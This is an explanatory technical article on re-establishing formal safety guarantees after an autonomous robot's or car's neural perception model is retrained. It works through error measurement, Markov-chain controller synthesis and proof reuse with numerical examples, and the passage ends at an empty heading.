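# Renewing formal guarantees after a model update: re-estimating uncertainty and re-synthesising the controller

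## Perception models, controllers and what a guarantee says

Many autonomous machines, from warehouse robots to experimental aircraft, use two pieces of software to decide how to act. A neural network, called the perception model, uses sensor data to estimate the situation, such as "another vehicle is on a collision course". A separate program, called the controller, chooses an action based on that estimate. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that such a machine will behave safely, or will do so with a stated probability. But the proof depends on facts about one version of the network, and engineers retrain networks, compress them and correct their mistakes. After each change, somebody has to check whether the proof still applies to the machine in use. Renewing the guarantee means measuring the new network's errors, verifying the network again where the proof requires that, recomputing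 the controller, and deploying the two together.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) describes an autonomous system as a loop of four components. A sensor, such as a camera or laser range finder, takes a reading of the current state of the world. The perception model turns the reading into an estimate of that state, and the controller turns the estimate into a command. The dynamics, the physical rules by which the system responds to commands, then produce a new state, from which the sensor takes its next reading. A wrong estimate therefore leads to a wrong command, which puts the system in a state it would not otherwise have reached.

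Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components*, use a small example of this loop. A mobile robot, such as one carrying goods in a warehouse, travels through a series of waypoints and may meet another moving vehicle. When the vehicle is near, the network takes five numbers (the horizontal and vertical distance to the vehicle, and the vehicle's speed, angle and angular velocity) and classifies the robot and vehicle as on a collision course or not. The controller then either sends the robot to the next waypoint or makes it wait before checking again. Waiting prevents collisions but lengthens the journey. Calinescu and colleagues assume that collisions cause damage and delay but no catastrophe, so they require a collision-free journey with a probability of at least 0.9 and, within that limit, the best available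 trade-off between safety and speed.

Engineers train the perception network on labelled examples because nobody has a usable definition, in terms of pixels or laser returns, of what a vehicle on a collision course looks like. The controller is a candidate for synthesis because it has a handful of possible inputs, two possible actions, and a requirement that an engineer can write down in logic. The survey *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Yin, Gao and Yu, 2024) separates synthesis from verification. Verification checks whether a finished system meets its specification, while synthesis computes the control decisions so that the specification holds. Engineers call the result "correct by construction". For the waypoint robot, synthesis has to set the controller parameters, which are the probabilities of waiting after each of the two predictions.

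Both verification and synthesis need a mathematical model of the system. Standard techniques can model the controller and the dynamics, as Watson and colleagues point out, but the sensor and the network are harder to model because modern networks are very large and sensor readings vary with conditions, such as the light, that are themselves hard to model. Any proof about the whole loop therefore needs a model of the sensor and the network that is simple enough to analyse.

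### Why a proof about the network is not enough

A neural network verifier is software that can prove that an output property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in a region, whereas a test set covers only finitely many. In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) rightly count this as an advantage over test accuracy. But *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) observes that most such methods treat the network in isolation.

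Checking a network in isolation leaves out how the whole system behaves over time, as work on ACAS Xu shows. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and an early prototype used 45 small networks to issue turn advisories. Researchers adopted these networks as a standard test case, and most of them checked properties of a single execution, such as whether the network commands a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) object that such a property does not cover how the aircraft responds to the turn, or what the network will advise a second later. They analysed the networks together with the flight dynamics, assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every advisory instantly, and an intruder that only flies straight. Even under these favourable assumptions,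 they found encounters that end in a collision.

The ACAS Xu networks act as the controller. A perception model's output passes through another program before it affects the physical world, so a proof about the perception model alone covers even less of what can lead to a crash. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) illustrates what a sound analysis of a camera-driven system has to bound at each step: the observations that can arise from the current states, the actions the controller can take on those observations, and the states those actions can lead to.

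### Four kinds of guarantee

A guarantee is a proved statement about a system's behaviour, together with the assumptions behind the proof. Four kinds are common in this field, and they differ in strength and in the object on which the engineer computed them. The second difference is more useful to anyone planning to update a network.

Local robustness is a property of one network at one input. A classifier is locally robust at an input if no other input within a small distance ε of it receives a different class; Calinescu and colleagues set ε to 0.05. For example, a network is robust at a particular reading of distance, speed and angle if no change of size 0.05 or less alters the prediction. The verifier computes the result using only the network's weights and that reading. The definition does not involve the true class, so a network can be robust at an input it misclassifies. Calinescu and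 colleagues therefore use robustness as a sign that a prediction is likely to be correct, and separately measure how often such predictions are correct.

A probability bound on system behaviour is a statement about the whole loop: "The robot completes its journey without a collision with a probability of at least 0.9." Computing one begins with uncertainty quantification, which means measuring how often, and in what way, the perception model is wrong. The usual instrument is a confusion matrix, a table of counts showing how the network classified test inputs of each true class. Calinescu and colleagues tested their robot's network on 49,000 samples and published the counts in two parts, which add up to this:

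| True situation | Predicted "collision course" | Predicted "no collision course" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a collision course | 5,088 | 533 | 5,621 |
| Not on a collision course | 9,713 | 33,666 | 43,379 |

The network misses 9.5% of real collision courses and raises a false alarm in 22.4% of harmless cases. A single accuracy figure, 79% here, would combine errors that lead to crashes with errors that only cause delays.

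These rates go into a Markov chain, which is a finite set of states with a probability attached to every transition between them. In the robot's case the states record such things as whether the other vehicle is near, whether it is on a collision course, what the network predicted and whether the robot is waiting. A parametric Markov chain leaves some of the probabilities as symbols. Write x₁ for the probability of waiting after the prediction "collision course" and x₂ for the probability of waiting after the prediction "no collision course". Calinescu and colleagues take from past journeys the figure that a nearby vehicle is on a collision course 25% of the time. Given a nearby vehicle, the chance that a single check sends the robot into a collision is then

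0.25 × [0.905 × (1 − x₁) + 0.095 × (1 − x₂)].

If the robot always waits after an alarm and never otherwise (x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0), only the missed collision courses remain, and the chance is about 2.4% for a single check. Probabilistic model checking computes such quantities exactly over the complete chain, including every path on which the robot waits, looks again and waits once more. It can also compute averages, such as the expected journey time. The programs PRISM and Storm do the calculation, and DeepDECS, the synthesis method of Calinescu and colleagues, uses it to find values of x₁ and x₂ that meet the requirement.

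A bound of this kind comes from a Markov chain containing one network's error rates and one set of controller parameters. The chain does not include the network's weights, so the approach works for networks of any size. But the bound depends on the test data, which must represent the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the system is meant to operate. Watson and colleagues report that TaxiNet, a Boeing network that helps an experimental system steer aircraft along taxiways, estimates the aircraft's heading correctly for 91.25% of images in a bright dataset but only 53.87% in a dark one. A chain built from the bright images therefore gives no bound on the risk of taxiing in the dark.

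A barrier certificate gives a guarantee without probabilities, such as "a robot that starts anywhere in the main aisle never enters the loading bay". The proof is a function that assigns a number to every state of the system. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions on that function. Its value must be zero or below at every permitted starting state. It must be above zero at every unsafe state. And from any state that is not unsafe, one step of the system under its controller must lead to a value no greater than the old value multiplied by a fixed constant between zero and one. The value starts at zero or below, and multiplying it by such a constant cannot make it positive, so the system never reaches an unsafe state.

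An engineer computes a barrier certificate for one control policy, one model of the dynamics and one set of unsafe states. If a new obstacle is placed in the aisle, the old certificate may fail even though no software has changed. Lv and colleagues use a version in which the controller receives the true state of the system. If the controller acts on a network's estimate instead, any certificate for the complete system depends on a further assumption about how far the estimate can differ from the true state.

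Statistical coverage guarantees that the set of labels a perception model returns contains the correct label with at least a chosen probability, such as 90%. It comes from conformal prediction, a method that replaces the model's single answer with a set of answers. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the procedure for a classifier. The engineer sets aside a calibration set of perhaps 500 labelled examples that were not used in training. Each example's score is one minus the probability that the network assigned to the correct class, so bad mistakes score high. For 90% coverage, the engineer sorts the 500 scores and takes the 451st smallest as a threshold. In general, the threshold is the score at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, for n examples and a permitted error rate α. For each new input,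 the system returns every class whose score would be at or below the threshold. For the robot, this set can contain both classes, a sign that the network cannot separate them on that input.

The coverage guarantee holds even if the network is poor, but a poor network produces large, unhelpful sets. The threshold comes from one network's scores on one calibration set, and the method assumes that future inputs resemble the calibration data. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) notes that this assumption fails when conditions shift, and that coverage is an average over all inputs and may not hold within any particular group of them. In the robot's test data, for example, only 11.5% of the samples were real collision courses, so sets could reach 90% coverage by containing the right answer in every harmless case but in just 13% of the dangerous ones. The 90% also applies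 to a single prediction, so it does not yet bound the robot's behaviour over a journey.

### Reasons for updating a perception model

Engineers may replace a network that already has a guarantee in order to make it faster. Ugare and colleagues mention quantization, which stores the network's weights at lower numerical precision, and pruning, which removes some of them. Both change the weights slightly and keep the task the same, so the new network should behave much like the old one on most inputs. Engineers may also repair a network by adjusting its weights to correct its answers on inputs it is known to get wrong, while trying to preserve its other answers. When a fleet in service yields examples that the original training set lacked, they may fine-tune the network on them, which means continuing its training from the existing weights. They may also adapt a network to a related task, which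 is called transfer learning.

When the environment changes, leaving the network alone may be the dangerous choice. In *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance*, Fan and Lin (2025) study a simulated robot much like the one at the waypoints. In their example, the network recognises 95% of collision courses at first, but only 8% after the surroundings change. If the controller stays the same, the computed probability of a collision-free move falls from 93.51% to 78.78%.

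They also ran simulations of about 150,000 moves, starting from a network deliberately trained on a narrow sample of encounters. When the encounters came from the full range of possibilities, the robot with the outdated network completed 78.6% of its moves safely. A robot that guessed at random completed 81.2% safely but took longer over each move, presumably because it stopped more often. Fan and Lin propose retraining the network during operation, measuring its errors again and synthesising new controller parameters to match.

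## How a guarantee is computed for one perception model

The DeepDECS method of Calinescu and colleagues needs four inputs: a trained perception model, a labelled test set, a Markov chain that describes the system as if its perception were perfect, and a list of requirements. It produces a set of controllers, each with a computed probability or expected cost for every requirement. Retraining the perception model changes the first input, so the engineer has to repeat every calculation that depends on it. Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues offer the networks, datasets and Markov models from both of their case studies for anyone to download on the method's project page, *DeepDECS*.

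### Stage 1: measuring the errors

A controller can make better decisions if it has information about which predictions to trust. DeepDECS therefore runs one or more checks (Calinescu and colleagues use two) on each prediction, first on the test set and later in operation.

The first is a confidence check. A classifier assigns a probability to each class, but the raw probabilities are usually a poor guide to how often it is right. The engineer corrects them by temperature scaling, which divides the network's internal scores by a constant fitted on held-out data. A prediction passes if its highest corrected probability is at least 0.8.

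The second check tests for local robustness within a distance of 0.05. An extra layer on the network determines this from a bound on how fast the network's output can change with its input. The results of the two checks need only carry some information about how likely a prediction is to be correct, not prove it correct.

The engineer sorts the test inputs by their check results and builds a separate confusion matrix for each group. With n checks there are up to 2ⁿ groups. In the robot example, using the confidence check alone, 28,843 of the 49,000 test inputs passed and 20,157 failed:

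| Prediction | Confidence check | Truly on a collision course (5,621 inputs) | Truly not on a collision course (43,379 inputs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision course | Passed | 2,302 (0.410) | 1,266 (0.029) |
| Collision course | Failed | 2,786 (0.496) | 8,447 (0.195) |
| No collision course | Passed | 180 (0.032) | 25,095 (0.579) |
| No collision course | Failed | 353 (0.063) | 8,571 (0.198) |

The figures in brackets are the probabilities used in the Markov chain. Each is a count divided by the total number of test inputs of the same true class, whatever their check result. For example, 180 divided by 5,621 gives 0.032, the probability that the network predicts "no collision course" and passes the check when there is a real collision course. Exactly one of the four outcomes occurs for each input, so the probabilities in each column add up to one, apart from rounding.

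Anyone reproducing the calculation should use the paper's general formula, equation (11), rather than the worked example printed after it. The example divides each count by the number of inputs of that class with the same check result, so 2,302 out of 2,482 becomes 0.93. It also misprints the count of 180 as 242. The 0.93 is the network's accuracy on collision courses that pass the check, but probabilities computed this way add up to two for each class, and in a Markov chain they must add up to one. They also leave out how often each class passes the check, which is 44% for real collision courses and 61% for harmless encounters.

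In the robot's past experience, 25% of nearby vehicles are on a collision course. Given that rate, a prediction of "no collision course" is wrong 3.9% of the time without the check. The check lets the controller distinguish predictions that are wrong 1.8% of the time from those that are wrong 9.6% of the time. The difference is even larger for alarms, of which 82% are real when they pass the check and 46% are real when they fail.

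The formula treats each true class separately, so the test set does not have to contain collision courses in the same proportion as the robot encounters them in operation. It does have to contain enough typical examples of each class. Calinescu and colleagues give inconsistent sizes for the test set. They describe the 49,000-sample counts as actual values from their evaluation, but elsewhere they describe the test set as 20% of 20,000 simulated encounters, which would be 4,000. Their published error rates match the larger set. If the smaller one were correct, and evenly split between the classes, the rarest outcomes in the table would have about 60 examples each.

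### Stage 2: adding the errors to the Markov model

Engineers first write the Markov model as though the controller could see the true state of the environment. Each state of the model records what the system is doing, the true state of the environment, the controller's current setting and whose turn it is to act. The system moves, then it observes the environment, then the controller decides.

In the model, the robot finds another vehicle 80% of the times it looks for one. The model also tracks time. Travelling to the next waypoint takes 9.95 time units, each wait takes 5, and setting off on a collision course adds 2.57, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2022).

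DeepDECS then adds two items to every state: the network's prediction and the check result. The original model had two possible observations, a vehicle on a collision course or not, and the new one has eight because each can come with either prediction and either check result. The probability of each is a product. For example, the probability that a nearby vehicle is on a collision course, goes unnoticed by the network and passes the check is 0.25 × 0.032, or 0.008.

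The controller also changes, so that its choice can depend on the prediction and the check result but no longer on the true state. The true state stays in the model because it determines whether a collision happens. Calinescu and colleagues prove that the resulting model is a valid Markov chain in which the controller's choices never depend on the true state.

A short program carries out this step. It reads the perfect-perception model from one file and the confusion matrices from another, then writes the combined model. If an update changes only the network's error rates, the engineer can keep the first file and replace the second.

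### Stage 3: choosing the controller parameters

With one check, the robot's controller has four parameters, one for each combination of prediction and check result. Each parameter is the probability that the robot waits after that combination. Calinescu and colleagues try every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 for each parameter, which gives 11⁴, or 14,641, candidate controllers. The model checker PRISM computes each candidate's probability of a collision-free trip and its expected time. The search discards candidates whose probability is below 0.9 and keeps the Pareto-optimal ones among the rest, meaning those that no other candidate beats on safety or speed without being worse on the other. An engineer then picks one.

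The robot's model is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose a vehicle is near. Let w be the probability that the controller waits, and m the probability that it sends the robot on while the vehicle is on a collision course. Since each look finds a vehicle 80% of the time, the chance of a collision before the next waypoint is

0.8m / (1 − 0.8w).

The denominator accounts for repeated waiting. Using the probabilities from stage 1, and counting a collision only when a vehicle is actually near, three possible controllers compare as follows:

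| When the robot waits | Chance of collision | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| After every alarm | 2.8% | 12.3 |
| After every alarm and, at random, after 30% of "no collision course" predictions | 2.5% | 14.3 |
| After every alarm and after every "no collision course" prediction that fails the check | 1.2% | 14.0 |

Adding waits at random makes the robot slower and barely safer. Using the check result to decide when to wait takes slightly less time and halves the risk.

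All three controllers comfortably meet the requirement of 0.9, but the model covers only the trip from one waypoint to the next. If ten such trips were independent and each just met the requirement, the robot would complete all ten without a collision only 35% of the time. With the safest controller in the table, the figure would be 89%. Getting a bound for a whole journey means either setting a stricter requirement for each trip or modelling the complete route.

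The model checker evaluates each candidate controller exactly for the given model, but the search covers only the points of the grid. Better controllers may lie between those points, and Calinescu and colleagues accept that finding the true Pareto-optimal set is generally infeasible. The robot may therefore be slower or less safe than it could be, but any controller the search accepts still meets the requirement in the model.

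### What imperfect perception can achieve

Calinescu and colleagues prove that for every controller relying on the network, there is a controller with perfect perception that gives the same value for every property they consider. For each true class, the second controller's waiting probability is the average of the first controller's waiting probabilities over the outcomes in the stage 1 table. For example, a robot that waits after every alarm behaves like a robot with perfect perception that waits at 90.5% of real collision courses and 22.4% of harmless encounters.

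An engineer can therefore test the requirements on the perfect-perception model before measuring any network. If no controller meets them there, better training will not help, and the engineer must change the requirements or some other part of the system.

A robot with perfect perception can meet some requirements that a robot using the network cannot. Suppose the robot must wait at every real collision course. With perfect perception, it could do so and still drive on in every harmless encounter. With the network, real collision courses produce all four outcomes in the table, including a "no collision course" prediction that passes the check. The robot would therefore have to wait after every outcome, and so in every harmless encounter too. Calinescu and colleagues show that whenever two true classes can lead to the same prediction with the same check result, there are infinitely many sets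 of requirements that can be met with perfect perception but not with the network.

A further theorem states that adding a check never makes the best available controller worse, because a controller can ignore the check by using the same parameter whether it passes or fails. Even a check that is always wrong is useful, because the controller can reverse its result. If a check gives random results, the error rates in its two groups are the same and synthesis gains nothing from it.

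The theorem assumes that the probabilities are known exactly, so it alone gives no reason to limit the number of checks. In practice, each additional check divides the same test data into smaller groups, which give less reliable estimates. A useless check could look informative by chance, and synthesis would then tune the controller to noise. This is a reason to stop at one or two checks when test data is limited.

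### The robot and the driver-monitoring system

For the robot, Calinescu and colleagues generated their data in a two-dimensional physics simulator, where the robot travelled ten units in a straight line and another vehicle started at a random position with a random speed and direction. They synthesised controllers with no checks, with each check alone and with both, and compared the results to what perfect perception would allow. One measure was the average distance from the ideal trade-offs to the nearest ones that the synthesised controllers offered. In the earlier version of the paper, this distance was 0.20 with no checks, 0.14 with the confidence check, 0.13 with the robustness check and 0.11 with both, so either check alone gave most of the improvement.

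They also ran the synthesised controllers in the simulator, on journeys of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 waypoints. The measured collision rates and travel times came closer to the model's predictions as the journeys got longer. This supports the modelling and the arithmetic. But the test data came from the same simulator, so the agreement is not evidence of how the robot would perform in a real warehouse.

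The second case study concerns a car that drives itself but may ask the driver to take over. A network classifies the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive, using data such as eye movement, heart rate, the car's speed and whether the driver is using a phone. The data came from a driving simulator study, and Calinescu and colleagues kept 25% of it for testing. The controller can activate any combination of a light, a sound and a vibration to alert the driver, which gives it eight options, including no alert.

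The model updates the driver's state every four seconds, with probabilities that depend on the alerts in use. It adds 1 to a risk score for each observation of a semi-attentive driver and 4 for an inattentive one. The alerts add to a separate nuisance score, with a maximum of 20 points per observation when all three are on and the driver is already attentive. Over a 45-minute trip, the expected risk must not exceed 100 and the expected nuisance must not exceed 6,000. A driver who was inattentive for a total of 100 seconds and otherwise attentive would reach the risk limit. Leaving all the alerts on for a driver who was attentive throughout would add about 13,500 to the nuisance score.

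Here the controller is deterministic, so it always gives the same combination of alerts for the same prediction and check result. Without checks there are 8³, or 512, possible controllers. One check raises the number to 262,144, and two checks that could pass or fail independently would raise it to about 69 billion. Calinescu and colleagues therefore used EvoChecker, a program that evolves candidates over successive generations and uses PRISM to score them. It evaluated up to 200,000 candidates for each set of checks, taking five hours on a small computing cluster.

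The checks made a larger difference than they did for the robot. According to the earlier version, the average distance from the ideal fell from 300 with no checks to 78 with the robustness check, 48 with the confidence check and 41 with both. The confidence check was clearly better here, whereas the robustness check had been slightly better for the robot. An engineer cannot assume that the best check for one perception model will be the best for another.

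Calinescu and colleagues compared both systems with a baseline in which synthesis assumed the network's outputs were correct. Only two of the baseline's supposedly optimal controllers for the robot were expected to meet the requirement, and none of those for the driver system was expected to meet both limits. The controllers' actual results also differed considerably from what synthesis had predicted.

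For the robot, the baseline was too pessimistic. The network raises far more false alarms than it misses collisions, so it classifies 39% of nearby vehicles as being on a collision course when only 25% are. Synthesis that treats these outputs as correct therefore overestimates the danger. If a network instead missed many collision courses and rarely raised false alarms, the baseline's guarantee would presumably overstate the robot's safety.

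### Assumptions behind the guarantee

DeepDECS assumes that the network does not change after the engineer has measured it. Calinescu and colleagues treat its errors as a fixed source of randomness because it is already trained and does not learn in service. They warn that the controllers may be inefficient or violate the requirements if the test set does not represent the operational design domain. Their example is an outdoor vision system trained in summer and used in winter, when snow has changed the landscape. Watson and colleagues handle known variations of this kind by building a separate error model for each environmental condition.

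Even with representative data, the measured frequencies equal the true probabilities only in the limit of infinite test data. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* that an unsafe system can pass verification if the model is fitted without confidence intervals.

The Markov chain also relies on the assumption that repeated predictions are independent. Each time the robot waits and looks again, the chain draws a new true state and a new prediction, regardless of the previous ones. A real network that misreads a slow-moving vehicle may well misread it again a few seconds later, because its input has hardly changed. Similarly, a network that interprets a driver's eye movements every four seconds may repeat the same error. A confusion matrix records how often errors occur, but not whether they occur in runs.

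The Markov model can also contain mistakes that no test of the network would reveal. In the robot model as printed, the entry for "on a collision course" changes only when the robot observes a vehicle. If the robot waits for a vehicle on a collision course, looks again and finds that it has gone, the old entry remains and the model counts the robot's safe departure as a collision. The entry also starts out as "on a collision course", so a trip on which no vehicle appears counts as a collision too. This second error alone would give every controller at least a 20% chance of a collision, so none could meet the requirement of 0.9. Since the published controllers do meet it, the printed model presumably differs from the one that produced them.

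The uncleared entry does seem to have affected the robot study by Fan and Lin, who use a similar model. Their computed safety figures, 93.51% before the surroundings changed and 78.78% afterwards, can be reproduced exactly by counting a vehicle as a danger even after it has left. Without that mistake, the same error rates give 98.7% and 79.1%. The mistake made the robot look less safe than it was, but it also understated the harm done by the change, giving a fall of about 15 percentage points instead of almost 20.

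Calinescu and colleagues list scalability as another limitation. Their networks had two and three classes, and they call for experiments with more classes. They also propose a monitor that would restart the whole process with new data when the system leaves its operational design domain.

Fan and Lin built a monitor of this kind for their simulated robot. It keeps a sliding window of the 1,000 most recent encounters and starts a repair if the network's accuracy on them drops below 90%, or if the robot's safety or travel time violates the requirements. After retraining, the repair continues to measurement and synthesis only if the new network scores at least 80% on an updated test set. A second copy of the perception and repair software runs the repair while the first keeps driving the robot, and then the two swap roles.

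When encounters came from the full range of possibilities, the robot completed 90.5% of its moves safely with repairs and 78.6% without. When the encounters drifted over time, the figures were 91.3% with repairs and 82.5% without. With repairs, the robot exceeded the required 90% in both cases, but only on average over the run. After a change in the surroundings, it kept using parameters computed for the old conditions until the next repair finished.

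## Why an update voids the guarantee, and what each kind of change affects

The guarantee for the waypoint robot is conditional. If the network makes errors at the measured rates, other vehicles appear as often as they have in the past, and the controller waits with the chosen probabilities, then the robot has at least a 0.9 probability of completing its trip without a collision. Once engineers replace the network, nobody knows whether the first condition still holds. The conclusion may still be true, since the new network may be at least as good as the old one, but it is no longer proven.

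*Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) describes the same problem for proofs about the network itself. Suppose an engineer has proved that a network f gives a safe output for every input in a set D. Fine-tuning changes f into a slightly different network f′, and inputs may appear in operation that lie outside D but that the proof should cover. The engineer must then show that f′ gives a safe output for every input in the enlarged set. The old proof is about a different function on a smaller set, so it is not enough by itself, although parts of it may be reusable.

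Cheng and Yan tried this on a one-tenth-scale vehicle with a camera, whose network turns each image into a point on the track to steer towards. They tuned the network four times in a row and ran a verifier on each version, which confirmed that the safety property still held every time. They left the image-processing layers unchanged and verified only the layers after them, which made the task easier. If the tuning had changed the earlier layers too, the later ones would have received different inputs, and the set D would have been out of date.

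Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Provably Safe Model Updates* that, without a guarantee in advance, engineers must fully re-evaluate an updated model before using it in a safety-critical setting. They add that this is often impractical because it takes too much computation or time, or because training data is missing. Engineers therefore have a strong incentive to look for a quicker sign that the new network is good enough.

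### A more accurate network can be less safe

Accuracy on a test set is the usual quick check, and Ugare and colleagues say that developers still rely mainly on it because verifiers have to start from scratch after even a slight modification. A simplified model of the robot at a single waypoint shows how accuracy can mislead. It compares the old network, which Calinescu and colleagues measured, with a hypothetical new one.

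As before, each time the robot looks, there is a vehicle on a collision course with probability 0.2, a harmless vehicle with probability 0.6 and no vehicle with probability 0.2. The robot waits after every alarm and otherwise proceeds. a₁ is the probability that it proceeds when the vehicle is on a collision course, and a₂ is the probability that it proceeds when the vehicle is harmless.

The earlier formula for the chance of a collision before the next waypoint then becomes

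P(collision) = 0.2a₁ / (0.2 + 0.2a₁ + 0.6a₂).

For the old network, a₁ is 0.095 and a₂ is 0.776. Suppose the engineers retrain it to reduce false alarms but keep the same controller. The new network recognises 95% of harmless encounters but detects only 55% of collision courses.

| | Old network | New network |
|---|---|---|
| Collision courses detected | 90.5% | 55% |
| Harmless encounters recognised | 77.6% | 95% |
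| Accuracy on the test set | 79% | 90% |
| Expected time for the trip | 12.3 | 11.0 |
| Probability of no collision | 0.972 | 0.895 |

The new network is more accurate and the robot is faster, but collisions are almost four times as frequent and the robot no longer meets its requirement of 0.9. Accuracy rises because the test set contains nearly eight harmless encounters for every collision course, so the improvement on harmless encounters outweighs the decline on collision courses. A test set with the proportions that the robot meets in operation would not have revealed the problem either, as accuracy would still have risen from 81% to 85%. New controller parameters can fix the problem, but they make the robot wait more.

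For this controller, the formula reduces the requirement to a₁ ≤ (1 + 3a₂)/9. A network that recognises 95% of harmless encounters must therefore detect at least 57.2% of collision courses. If the retrained network had detected 58% instead of 55%, the requirement would still have held with the old controller, but accuracy on the test set would have been only a third of a percentage point higher. An engineer has to measure the error rates for each class to tell these two networks apart.

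An update that improves both rates makes the robot safer in this model, because the collision probability falls when a₁ falls and when a₂ rises. But this holds only for a controller that uses only the network's prediction.

### Run-time checks change with the network

The better controllers for the robot also use the result of a confidence or robustness check on each prediction. Both checks depend on the network, because the engineer fitted the confidence correction to the old network's scores and must recompute the bound behind the robustness check whenever the weights change.

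In Calinescu and colleagues' data, the old network correctly classifies 95% of the harmless encounters that pass the confidence check and 50% of those that fail it. These figures depend on both the network and the check. A retrained network could have the same overall error rates but divide its predictions quite differently between passing and failing the check.

With the old network, the controller that waits after every alarm and after every "no collision course" prediction that fails the check has a 1.2% risk of a collision on one trip. Suppose a retrained network makes the same number of errors of each kind but is so overconfident that every prediction passes the check. The robot then waits only after alarms, and the risk rises to 2.8%. Comparing only the ordinary confusion matrices would not reveal this change, so engineers need to measure the error rates again, separately for predictions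 that pass the check and those that fail it.

Conformal prediction depends on the network in the same way. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) describes a method that puts each calibration question to a language model several times and takes the most frequent answer. The model's "reliability level" is the number of questions for which that answer is correct, divided by one more than the total number of questions. On a set of school mathematics problems, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reached 94.6% and the smaller GPT-4.1-nano 89.8%. Keeping the old figure after replacing the larger model with the smaller one would overstate reliability by almost five percentage points.

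### What each kind of change affects

The table below shows which parts of the earlier work each kind of change affects. It lists the changes separately, but in practice they often occur together. For instance, a new sensor usually leads to retraining. "Measure again" means that the old figures no longer support the guarantee, even if the new ones turn out to be similar.

| Change | Error rates | Robustness certificates | Run-time check results | Structure of the Markov model | Controller |
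|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Measure again | Lapse, unless a bound on the change covers them | Measure again | Same | Test against the requirements; re-synthesise if it fails |
| Full retraining | Measure again | Lapse | Measure again | Same | Test; re-synthesise if it fails |
| Compression | Measure again | Lapse, unless a bound on the change covers them | Measure again | Same | Test; re-synthesise if it fails |
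| New classes | Measure again, with a larger confusion matrix | Lapse | Measure again | New states and new parameters | Re-synthesise |
| New sensor, same network | Measure again on data from the new sensor | Still true, but perhaps for readings that no longer occur | Measure again | Usually the same | Test; re-synthesise if it fails |
| Recalibrated confidence | Same overall, different for each check result | Still true | Measure the confidence check again | Same | Test if it uses the confidence check |
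| Changed environment | Measure again on data from the new conditions | Still true, but for fewer of the readings that occur | Measure again | Often the same, with different probabilities | Test; re-synthesise if it fails |

Recalibration is the mildest change. Temperature scaling does not alter which score is the largest, so the predicted class stays the same and only the number of predictions that reach the 0.8 threshold changes. This still alters the robot's behaviour if the controller waits whenever a prediction falls below the threshold.

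Adding a class has the widest effect. It adds states to the Markov model, and the old controller has no instruction for the new prediction. Suppose engineers add a fourth class, "asleep", to the driver-monitoring system. The number of possible controllers rises from 512 to 4,096 without run-time checks, and from 262,144 to almost 17 million with one check. The engineers also have to find out how often drivers fall asleep and how often each combination of alerts wakes them, which they cannot learn by testing the network.

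When only the sensor or the environment changes, the robustness certificates remain true, but they become less useful as the readings in operation move away from those the engineer checked. To handle this, Cheng and Yan monitor the network in operation and extend the range recorded on the original data when a value inside the network goes beyond it. The proof then has to cover the added part, even though the network is the same.

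A changed environment also alters probabilities unrelated to perception. If the warehouse becomes busier and half of all nearby vehicles are on a collision course instead of a quarter, the probability that the old network and controller complete a trip without a collision falls from 0.97 to 0.93, even though the network is no worse at recognising either kind of encounter.

### When a small update is provably harmless

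An engineer can sometimes prove that a small update, such as compression or fine-tuning with a low learning rate, does not affect the guarantee. The proof requires a bound on the change in the network's output over every input that the guarantee covers.

*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) gives a condition under which pruning does not change a classifier's predictions near a given reading. The margin is the gap between the classifier's highest class score and the next highest. Suppose that, for every input within a small distance of the reading, each class score differs by at most τ between the original and pruned networks. If one network's margin is greater than 2τ for all these inputs, the other predicts the same class for all of them, because the leading score can fall by at most τ and a rival can rise by at most τ. With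 a margin of 0.5 and a τ of 0.2, a gap of at least 0.1 remains. With a τ of 0.3, a rival could overtake the leading score, so the engineer has to verify the new network directly.

The paper uses the condition to transfer a proof from a pruned network to the original, but the reasoning works in both directions. Finding τ is difficult because it must bound the difference between the two networks for every input in the region, and the largest difference observed on test inputs does not guarantee this.

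Ugare and colleagues prove a limit on the change in the weights instead. It applies when an update alters only the last layer. Let δ be the size of the change, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the individual weights. The old proof still works for the new network if

δ ≤ (margin of the old proof) / (‖C‖ × η),

where C is the list of coefficients that defines the property and η is the greatest length that the vector of values entering the last layer can have. A property that compares two class scores has coefficients 1 and −1, so ‖C‖ is about 1.41. If the margin were 2 and η were 50, the limit on δ would be 0.028. Spread evenly over a last layer of 2,560 weights, that allows each weight to change by about 0.0006.

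Rounding and most fine-tuning affect many layers at once. Ugare and colleagues leave a bound for such changes to future work, and in their experiments they run the verifier on each updated network. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues instead compute a certified region of safe weights before the update, a step that belongs to the design of the system.

### What small updates do in practice

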